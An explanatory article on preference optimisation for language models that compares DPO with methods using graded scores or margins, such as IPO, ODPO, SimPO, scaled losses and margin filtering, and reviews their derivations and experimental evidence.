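# Preference optimisation with graded scores and margins: MMPO, SteerLM, DPA and related methods

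## From binary preferences to graded scores

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which a language model learns to produce the kinds of response that people prefer. The training data is usually a set of comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the model on such comparisons without reinforcement learning. Its labels are binary, so a slightly better response gets the same label as a much better one. Developers often have more information, such as a rating out of ten for each response, a count of votes, or an annotator's judgement that one response is "much better" than the other. Any such label is a graded signal. A family of methods published since 2023 is designed to use graded signals, and most of them modify the DPO loss.

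### Reward models and the KL penalty

A chat model starts as a network trained on a very large corpus to predict text. Developers first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) that the SFT objective does not separate major errors from minor ones, so an invented fact in a summary counts no worse than a badly chosen synonym. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one.

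Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on those easy judgements. Its first product is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Annotators give choices rather than numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

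The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when $y_1$'s reward is higher by 1, and 0.993 when it is higher by 5. Training the reward model minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

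In the last step of RLHF the language model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, learns to earn high reward:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Developers usually optimise this objective with the PPO algorithm, which needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training and is hard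 to tune.

### The DPO loss

DPO optimises the same objective more directly. Its derivation has three steps, starting from an already known closed form for the policy that maximises the objective.

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted to favour responses with high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is infeasible.

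Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The final step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel and the preference probability can be written in terms of the optimal and reference policies. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown optimal policy with the policy being trained and fitted it by maximum likelihood.

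The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the implicit reward of a response. The implicit reward gap is

$$\Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

and in this notation the DPO loss for one pair is simply $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$.

Δ measures change from the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so Δ is 0 for every pair, even where the reference policy assigns the worse response a much higher probability. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, Δ equals the difference between the two true rewards, which follows from dividing the closed form above for $y_w$ by the same expression for $y_l$. The right size for Δ therefore differs from pair to pair.

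The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so gradient descent raises Δ, and does so less strongly as Δ grows. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.5 when Δ is 0, 0.119 when Δ is 2, and 0.007 when Δ is 5. It scales the update to the model's parameters, which raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

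DPO worked well in its original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### What a graded signal looks like

The simplest graded signal is a score, a single number for a single response. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset in which four language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10 on criteria such as helpfulness and how well they follow the instruction. GPT-4 sees all four answers together when it rates them on separate criteria, which may help it hold a consistent standard. But it sees each answer alone when it gives the overall score, so any two overall scores being compared were given on separate occasions.

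Votes can also serve as graded scores. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits, each between two comments that people wrote under the same Reddit post, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one, as *VPO* (2024) explains. Older comments have had more time to gather votes, so a comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and has not been visible for longer. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this rule as a guard against bias towards older posts. Vote counts have no upper limit, and a lead of seven votes in a busy forum is not equivalent to a lead of seven points out of ten.

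A single score doesn't show why one response is better than another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, worried that models trained on preferences alone would learn incidental patterns in the data, especially that longer answers tend to win. Their team at NVIDIA had annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other four attributes together accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. Annotators rated each response on its own, which saves labour because the number of ratings grows linearly with the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons grows quadratically.

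Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the five attributes and the scale but changed the procedure. They collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts and had at least three people rate each response. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other so that the scores would be better calibrated. After the team and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations, Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.791 for helpfulness but only about 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Scores for different attributes therefore differ greatly in reliability, even after this much filtering.

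Annotators can also grade the pair itself. While rating the HelpSteer2 responses, they also marked one response in each pair as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which gives a preference strength from −3 to 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these judgements. Annotators could mark "neither response is valid" but could not choose a tie, because the team wanted them to look for small differences rather than avoid a choice. Three to five people judged each pair. The team averaged the three closest judgements, dropped pairs with too much disagreement or an average that rounded to zero, and kept 7,118 pairs. Meta used a similar scale for Llama 2, with four labels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

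The same annotation task produced both the ratings and the preference strengths, and the two mostly agree. Preference strength correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale is too coarse to capture some differences that people see when they compare two responses side by side.

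Either kind of label yields a quality margin, $m$. It is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, or the stated strength of preference converted to a number.

### Pairs A and B

Suppose an AI judge scores two pairs of responses out of ten. In pair A, the preferred response gets a 9 and the rejected one an 8. In pair B, they get a 9 and a 2. DPO uses only which response was preferred in each pair and ignores the size of the score gap.

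| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | Margin $m$ | DPO's push at Δ = 0 | DPO's push at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.119 |

How strongly training widens the gap in a pair depends only on Δ. If the two pairs have the same Δ, training treats them alike, and it keeps widening the gap in pair A well beyond what the ratings justify.

Developers routinely convert graded scores into binary preferences. When the HelpSteer2 team trained a model with DPO, it labelled the response with the higher helpfulness score as preferred and ignored the size of the difference, so a pair scored 4 and 0 was treated the same as a pair scored 3 and 2. The team also dropped pairs with equal scores, which left 7,221 training pairs, or about seven in ten of the original pairs.

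### The case against binary labels

The most mathematical objection is that the loss has no finite minimum. This holds when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the training label amounts to a preference probability of exactly 1. The sigmoid never reaches 1 at any finite value, so the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ keeps falling as the reward gap Δ grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy therefore gives the rejected response probability 0 for every value of $\beta$, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference stops working.

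They illustrated the problem with toy choices among three responses. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO drove the probability of a response that won all its comparisons to 1, and that of a response with no wins to 0. The second result is more worrying for language models, because the space of possible responses is enormous and most of those in a dataset appear only once or twice. They argue that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that such labels call for. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, add that a reward model trained on labels of 1 has the same flaw in its loss.

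The infinite optimum shows which way DPO drifts, but how much this matters in a real training run is less clear. The push shrinks to 0.007 by the time Δ reaches 5, and developers stop training while Δ is still finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy. Their experiments use a handful of abstract actions and no language model.

They proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for one pair as $(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, with IPO's penalty coefficient in place of $\beta$. Training raises Δ to one half and then stops, and if Δ overshoots, the loss brings it back down. The penalty works again because, with a larger coefficient, a smaller change in probabilities produces the same Δ.

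IPO does not use the margin, however, so pair A and pair B get the same target of one half. The target is also relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the worse response a higher probability. IPO also did poorly in the one comparison that Kim and colleagues ran. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback and scored it on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The SFT model scored 6.84, DPO raised it to 7.40, and IPO lowered it to 6.50. One model and one dataset are limited evidence, but a finite target evidently does not guarantee a better model.

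Another complaint is that DPO penalises good responses that narrowly lose. Most developers would be glad to see the response rated 8 in pair A, yet each training step pushes its probability down with the same weight as it would for the response rated 2 in pair B. The argument also assumes that the good response wins no other comparison, which is always true when a prompt has only two responses.

The policy should learn that a 9 is better than an 8, but the closed form of the optimal policy also fixes how much the odds should shift, and a small difference in reward calls for a small shift. Narrow losses are common. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about a third of all pairs ended as "slightly better" for one side, which is more than four in ten of the pairs that had a winner. The loser is "pushed down" only relative to the winner. Its own probability can end up higher or lower than it began, because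 the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses and all responses share the same parameters.

Binary labels also omit absolute quality. A pair rated 9 and 8 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 1, though neither response in the second pair is worth imitating. This is because the Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences only from differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in a lemma. The HelpSteer2 team saw this as a reason to train reward models on ratings, since under a Bradley-Terry reward model, a reward of 4 on one prompt does not mean a better response than a reward of 2 on another.

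Whether losing the absolute level of the scores does any harm depends on what else the training data contains. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. However, their result concerns a policy that can consider every possible response, while a fixed dataset offers two. If those two are rated 2 and 1, DPO tries to raise the probability of the first relative to the second, and the label doesn't indicate that some third response would be better than both. The margin doesn't help either, because it is 1 for this pair and also 1 for a pair rated 5 and 4. Only a method that uses the scores themselves can tell a poor pair from a good one, and this is an important difference among the methods that use graded signals.

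### Can many binary labels stand in for a score?

A serious counter-argument is that binary labels also carry information about strength, provided there are enough of them. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 73 choose the first. The combined DPO loss over these labels has its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.73$, at a finite Δ of about 1. If people split 99 to 1, the minimum would be at about 4.6. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the estimated preference probabilities converge on the true ones as the dataset grows. On this view, a graded signal reduces the number of labels needed, but enough binary comparisons would reveal the same information.

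Preference datasets seldom look like that. Most contain one label per pair, and a single label always makes the preference look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference probability of 0.8 that looks like 1 in a small sample. With that probability, three independent annotators would all choose the favoured response about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51). A single annotator would choose it in four cases out of five and get the direction wrong in the fifth. Even where several people judge the same pair, dataset makers tend to average their verdicts into one. SHP reduces each comparison to a single preferred comment, though hundreds of people may have voted.

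A network could in principle make up for some of this by pooling across pairs. If many pairs are close contests between similar responses and their labels conflict, a network that treats the pairs as similar minimises its loss by giving them all a small Δ. This stops working once the network has enough capacity and enough passes over the data to memorise each pair separately, because it then fits every label as a preference with probability 1.

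The counter-argument also relies on disagreement between people tracking the size of the difference in quality, which it often does not. If a thousand people compare two copies of a response, one of them with a typo, nearly all may pick the clean copy. The preference probability is then close to 1, although the difference in quality is trivial. Amini and colleagues make this distinction when they say that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one response is better than another, but not how much better it is. Ratings can therefore hold information that no number of binary votes would supply. For the same reason, a developer who converts a rating margin into a preference probability, or into a target for Δ, is assuming something about how the two are related.

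## The margin as an offset, a weight or a filter

The simplest way to use a quality margin is to keep DPO's binary label and change how much each pair affects training. Developers can subtract an amount from Δ inside the sigmoid (an offset), multiply the pair's loss by a number (a weight), or discard pairs whose margin is too small (a filter). Each takes a line or two of code. But the binary label still implies a preference probability of exactly 1, so these changes alone don't give DPO a finite minimum.

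### Llama 2's margin term

Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023 with a graded offset. The team converted its annotators' four levels of preference into a number $m$ and subtracted it inside the Bradley-Terry loss, which Wang and colleagues write for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Under the ordinary loss, a lead of 1 for the preferred response gives a loss of 0.31. With $m = 3$, the same lead gives a loss of 2.13, and the lead has to reach 4 before the loss falls to 0.31. Training therefore spreads two responses further apart when annotators saw a large difference between them. Wang and colleagues tested this loss using the preference strengths in HelpSteer2-Preference, from 1 to 3, as $m$.

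### ODPO: the same term in the DPO loss

Amini and colleagues applied the idea to policies and called the result DPO with an offset, or ODPO. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - o), \qquad o = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, $f$ is any increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. When $\alpha = 0$, the loss is the same as DPO's. The scores can come from a classifier or human ratings, or annotators can state the difference directly.

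The push that widens the gap in a pair is now $\sigma(o - \Delta)$ instead of $\sigma(-\Delta)$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $f$ leaves the score difference unchanged, pair A, with ratings of 9 and 8, has an offset of 0.5, and pair B, with ratings of 9 and 2, has an offset of 3.5.

| Pair | Offset | DPO's push at Δ = 0 | ODPO's push at Δ = 0 | DPO's push at Δ = 2 | ODPO's push at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
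| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.119 | 0.818 |

The push on the two pairs is fairly similar at first, because it can never exceed 1 and so even a very large offset can only double it at Δ = 0. The ratio grows as training goes on. By Δ = 2 the push on pair B is 4.5 times the push on pair A, and the ratio approaches 20 as Δ increases further. An offset therefore has most of its effect late in training, when the push on narrow pairs is close to zero but the push on wide ones is not.

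The table also shows that pair A gets a stronger push than it does under DPO. A positive offset never weakens the push on a narrow pair in absolute terms. This version of ODPO therefore doesn't help a developer who worries about penalising a good response that narrowly lost, except that wide pairs count for more by comparison.

$\alpha$ is awkward to choose because the right value depends on two unrelated scales. The offset depends on the rating scale, so the same $\alpha$ has a different effect on a five-point scale than on a ten-point one. Δ is $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy has to shift that difference by 7 for Δ to match pair B's offset, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it has to shift it by 35. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the best scaling may depend on the task.

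### Gumbel noise and the softmax margin

Why subtract the margin inside the sigmoid rather than use it somewhere else? Amini and colleagues answer with a model of noisy rewards. Suppose each response has a reward $R$ equal to its implicit reward plus random noise, and suppose the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, here centred on Δ, and the cumulative curve of a logistic distribution is a sigmoid. Two results follow:

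$$P(R_w - R_l > 0) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad P(R_w - R_l > o) = \sigma(\Delta - o)$$

The left-hand equation is the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO maximises that probability. ODPO maximises the one on the right, the probability that the preferred response leads by more than the offset.

The algebra is sound, but it treats the score difference as a minimum for the noisy lead. One could equally treat it as a measurement of that lead, so that two ratings differing by an amount equivalent to $o$ imply a lead of about $o$. The likelihood of a lead of exactly $o$ is the logistic density $\sigma(\Delta - o)\,\sigma(o - \Delta)$, which is highest at $\Delta = o$. The same noise model therefore also supports a loss with a finite target, and the choice between the two losses depends on what one thinks a rating means.

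ODPO also has an older relative in the softmax margin, which Gimpel and Smith proposed in 2010 for other language-processing tasks. Their method adds a cost to the score of each wrong answer during training, so the right answer has to beat a serious error by more than it has to beat a trivial one. With only two responses, this gives

$$\log \frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l + \text{cost}}} = \log \sigma(\Delta - \text{cost})$$

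where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. This is ODPO with the offset as the cost. The equivalence holds only while the offset is zero or more, because a cost cannot be negative, and in several of ODPO's own experiments the offset often was.

### Constant margins

Some methods subtract the same amount from every pair. SLiC, from 2023, trains the model until the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by a constant $\delta$. As Amini and colleagues stress, $\delta$ is a setting that the developer picks once and does not depend on the responses. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, puts a constant $\gamma$ inside a log-sigmoid loss:

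$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $a$ is a response's average log-probability per token, which is its total log-probability divided by its length $|y|$, and $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages for the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO uses this average, multiplied by $\beta$, as its reward and has no reference policy. The loss looks like ODPO's, but the margin $\gamma$ is the same for every pair, so SimPO needs no graded scores. Two pairs with the same reward difference therefore get the same gradient weight.

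Unlike a log-sigmoid loss, which never reaches zero, SLiC's hinge loss falls linearly and reaches zero once the preferred response's lead is $\delta$. Beyond that point, the pair contributes no gradient.

### An offset sets no stopping point

The loss keeps pushing Δ up for pair B even after Δ passes the offset of 3.5. Subtracting $o$ shifts DPO's loss curve to the right without changing its shape, so $-\log\sigma(\Delta - o)$ keeps falling however large Δ becomes. At Δ = 3.5 the push on pair B is 0.5, the same as DPO's push on a pair before training, when Δ = 0. The push falls to 0.182 at Δ = 5 and to 0.0015 at Δ = 10, but it stays positive.

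For a pair with a fixed label, then, the optimal gap is still infinite, as it is in DPO. With a larger offset, training takes longer to slow down. By the time the developer stops training, pair B will usually have a wider gap than pair A. That may be good enough, but the final gaps depend on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as the ratings.

When labels conflict, the loss still has a finite minimum, but the offset moves it. With votes split 73 to 27, an offset of 0.5 on every label moves the minimum from a Δ of about 1 to about 1.27. If the votes are the only evidence, the offset therefore makes the policy more confident than they justify.

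### ODPO's experiments

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO on three tasks, using models that are small by current standards. For sentiment control, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 25,000 film reviews, then gave it the openings of reviews and sampled two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations. DPO used only the ranking of the two scores, while ODPO also used the logarithm of the score difference as its offset, with $\alpha = 1$.

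The aim was to make the reviews positive while staying close to the SFT model, so the team measured average positivity and KL divergence from the SFT model for each run. They trained each method with 14 values of $\beta$ and sampled from each model twice, which gave 28 points per method. They then checked which method produced the points on the Pareto front, which are those that no other point beats on both measures.

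The toxicity control experiment used the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 10,000 prompts chosen because they were somewhat toxic. A toxicity classifier supplied the scores, and the offset was again logarithmic.

| Task | Preference pairs | ODPO's share of the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5,000 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 7,500 | 66% |
| Sentiment | 10,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 8,000 | 100% |
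| Toxicity | 9,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 10,000 | 57% |

A method's share of the front doesn't show how far ahead it is. In the sentiment task with $\beta = 0.5$, ODPO's average positivity was 0.03 to 0.04 higher than DPO's, at a lower KL divergence. With 5,000 pairs, ODPO reached 0.76 at a divergence of 0.35, compared with 0.72 at 0.39 for DPO. With 10,000 pairs, ODPO reached 0.89 at 18.73, compared with 0.86 at 32.32 for DPO.

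ODPO's advantage looks larger in the toxicity task. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. At 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up. That is a surprisingly large change for 1,000 extra pairs, and DPO may not have trained for long enough on the smaller sets, since more pairs also mean more updates. If so, ODPO learned faster, which is useful, but this would not show that it ends up with a better model. In these tasks, the same classifier also supplied the training scores and evaluated the results, so they test how well a method transfers a classifier's scores to a policy, not whether people prefer the text.

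The summarisation task is closer to ordinary preference training. The team trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 Reddit posts about relationships, with pairs of summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 100 test posts with human-written ones. The test used five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. ODPO's average win rate was higher than DPO's at all five, and the difference was significant at two.

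In direct comparisons with DPO, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, the standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly different from an even split. ODPO did significantly better than DPO against human-written summaries at two settings, but at one of them, temperature 0, the two models were level head to head. The human ratings are therefore only weak evidence that ODPO is better.

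### What the logarithm does

The choice of $f$ has more effect than it first appears to. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so a logarithmic offset lowers the bar for any pair whose scores differ by less than 1. Write $m$ for the score difference. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - \log m) = \log\big(1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}\big)$$

and the push at Δ = 0 is $m/(1+m)$. In the sentiment task, negative continuations scored between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two continuations of opposite sentiment therefore differed by 1 to 2, for a push of 0.5 to 0.67. Two of the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5, for a push of no more than 0.33, and if they differed by only 0.05 the push was 0.048. DPO gives all of these pairs a push of 0.5.

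So in this experiment ODPO mainly reduced the weight of near-ties. Pairs that the classifier scored almost equally had almost no influence, while clear pairs gained at most a third more weight. This is nearly the opposite of the intuitive account, in which a good response must beat a bad one by a larger margin. In the summarisation task the scores were whole numbers, so no difference was below 1. If the offset was the logarithm of that difference, a one-point win had zero offset and counted exactly as it does in DPO.

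An ablation suggests that reducing the influence of near-ties helps. Amini and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with 5,000 pairs and three kinds of offset. With the logarithm of the score difference, the policy reached a positivity of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the plain difference, which is always positive, it reached the same positivity at a divergence of about 1. The difference between the logarithms of the two scores fell in between. But all three beat DPO, so positive offsets also help somewhat on their own.

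They also varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 with 7,500 pairs. Larger values led to higher positivity and more drift from the SFT model, so to some extent $\alpha$ controls the trade-off between reward and drift, much as $\beta$ does.

None of these ablations gives every pair the same offset, so they cannot separate the benefit of a graded margin from the benefit of having any margin. The closest comparison is a run of SLiC with a constant margin of 1, which never reached the Pareto front. But SLiC also lacks ODPO's log-sigmoid loss and its comparison with the reference policy, so its poor result is weak evidence about the benefit of grading.

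### Weighting the loss

A margin can also sit outside the logarithm. Wang and colleagues proposed this form for reward models under the name scaled Bradley-Terry, and the version for policies is

$$-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

For whole-number margins, weighting each pair's loss by its margin has the same average effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the dataset and a "slightly better" pair once. With raw margins of 1 and 7, the push at Δ = 0 is 0.5 on pair A and 3.5 on pair B, and at Δ = 2 it is 0.119 and 0.834. Pair B's weight stays seven times pair A's throughout training. Unlike an offset, a weight doesn't require assuming that the gap in rewards should be at least as large as the margin.

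A weight leaves the loss minimum for a consistently labelled pair at infinity, because multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't move its lowest point. When labels conflict, a weight has a stronger effect than an offset and can overturn a majority. Suppose 73 people find the first response slightly better, with a weight of 1, and 27 find the second much better, with a weight of 3. The total weight is then 73 for the first response and 81 for the second, and the minimum moves from a Δ of about 1 in favour of the first response to about 0.1 in favour of the second. Whether a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones is a question about values as much as statistics.

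A weighted loss can include a stopping point. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, trained policies for problems such as choosing which stops a delivery route should include. Their loss gives the preference for the better solution in a pair a weight of $1 + \lambda g$, where $g$ is the reward gap divided by the average gap in the batch and $\lambda$ is a setting. It gives the reverse preference a constant weight of 1. The two terms balance when the policy's preference probability is $(1+\lambda g)/(2+\lambda g)$. With $\lambda = 1$, this probability is close to one half for near-ties, two thirds for an average gap and four fifths for a gap three times as large as the average.

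The constant term effectively turns the weight into a soft target. Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat unweighted preference optimisation on all four kinds of problem they tested. But their rewards are exact, because a computer can add up the value of a route. Ratings of a chatbot's answers are much noisier, and that noise carries through the margin into the weight.

### Three losses on the same data

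The HelpSteer2-Preference project made the most direct comparison of offsets and weights. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with the regular loss, Llama 2's margin loss and the scaled loss. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. They then repeated the comparison starting from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. They also turned each loss into a DPO objective and trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a policy on the same preference data.

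| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after training on ratings | MT-Bench (policy) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (policy) | Arena-Hard (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Among the reward models, the scaled loss came first both times. When training from scratch, the margin loss tied with the regular loss overall, but scored 4.1 points higher on safety tasks and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings had scored 93.0 before any preference training, and only the scaled loss of the three improved on that score.

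The margin loss may have done little because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed scale. Doubling every reward doubles the gap between every pair of responses, so training can satisfy a margin of 3 by scaling up all the rewards. This would not change RewardBench results, which depend only on which response scores higher. A weight instead changes which pairs take priority when the model cannot fit all of them, which can change how it ranks responses.

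The lead of 1.2 points is limited evidence for the scaled loss, because the comparison has only one score for each loss and its benchmark, RewardBench, has become less useful. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, dropped RewardBench because the best models scored above 95% and some of its tasks contain clues to the right answer, such as correct and incorrect maths answers in different formats. They kept the scaled loss, citing the earlier result, and used it to train reward models on a new dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Those models did very well on two harder benchmarks, but the main experiments vary the data and not the loss, so the results are not further evidence for weighting.

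The policy results are much closer together, though Wang and colleagues concluded that scaled DPO performed best and that preference strength is therefore worth modelling. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers with a reference model's and corrects for length, the three scores lie within 0.7 points of each other, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users, they lie within 0.3 points, with confidence intervals of nearly ±3 points. The gap is slightly larger on MT-Bench, but the team also used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep. All three policies scored about 3 points below the original Llama model on Arena-Hard. A model trained with reinforcement learning on fresh responses reached 85.0, which makes the choice among the three DPO losses look minor.

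The settings may also have kept the margin from having much effect. The team lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 for regular DPO and 0.001 for the other two. If this coefficient is $\beta$, as it normally is in DPO, then at 0.001 the log-ratio difference has to shift by 1,000 for Δ to reach 1, which is unlikely in a short run. Δ would have stayed close to 0, giving the three levels of preference nearly equal pushes of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The test therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from a well-tuned offset, but it provides no evidence of one, and the evidence for the scaled loss comes from reward models.

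### Filtering by margin

A filter is a weight that can only be 0 or 1. Developers set a threshold and train only on pairs whose margin is at least that large, because a binary label is least misleading when the difference is large. When the margin is small, a small error in either rating could reverse the winner, and even a correct winner doesn't justify a preference probability of 1. Filtering discards data, and it ignores the size of the margin in the pairs it keeps.

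Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset and colleagues, 2024) uses such a filter. It seeks a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time according to a given judge. The practical version runs DPO in rounds. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from the published description in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the current policy generates five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o scores these and an answer of its own from 0 to 6. The team pairs answers that score at least 5 with answers that score at least two points lower, and trains on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. They reduce the required gap to one point when the policy's answer beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to favour its own writing.

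The filter here is part of the theoretical justification for using DPO's label of 1. In the exact algorithm, a response's reward is its expected win rate against the current policy, and the training label for a pair is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the label cannot exceed $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. A label of 1 is a reasonable approximation only if one rescales the rewards and keeps pairs with a wide gap. Tsai and colleagues note that a wide gap on a scoring rubric is not the same as a wide gap in win rate, and that they did not measure how good the approximation is.

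They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds at each of five minimum margins and measured its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its win rate before training was 31.7%.

| Minimum margin | Pairs kept | Average score of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
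| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

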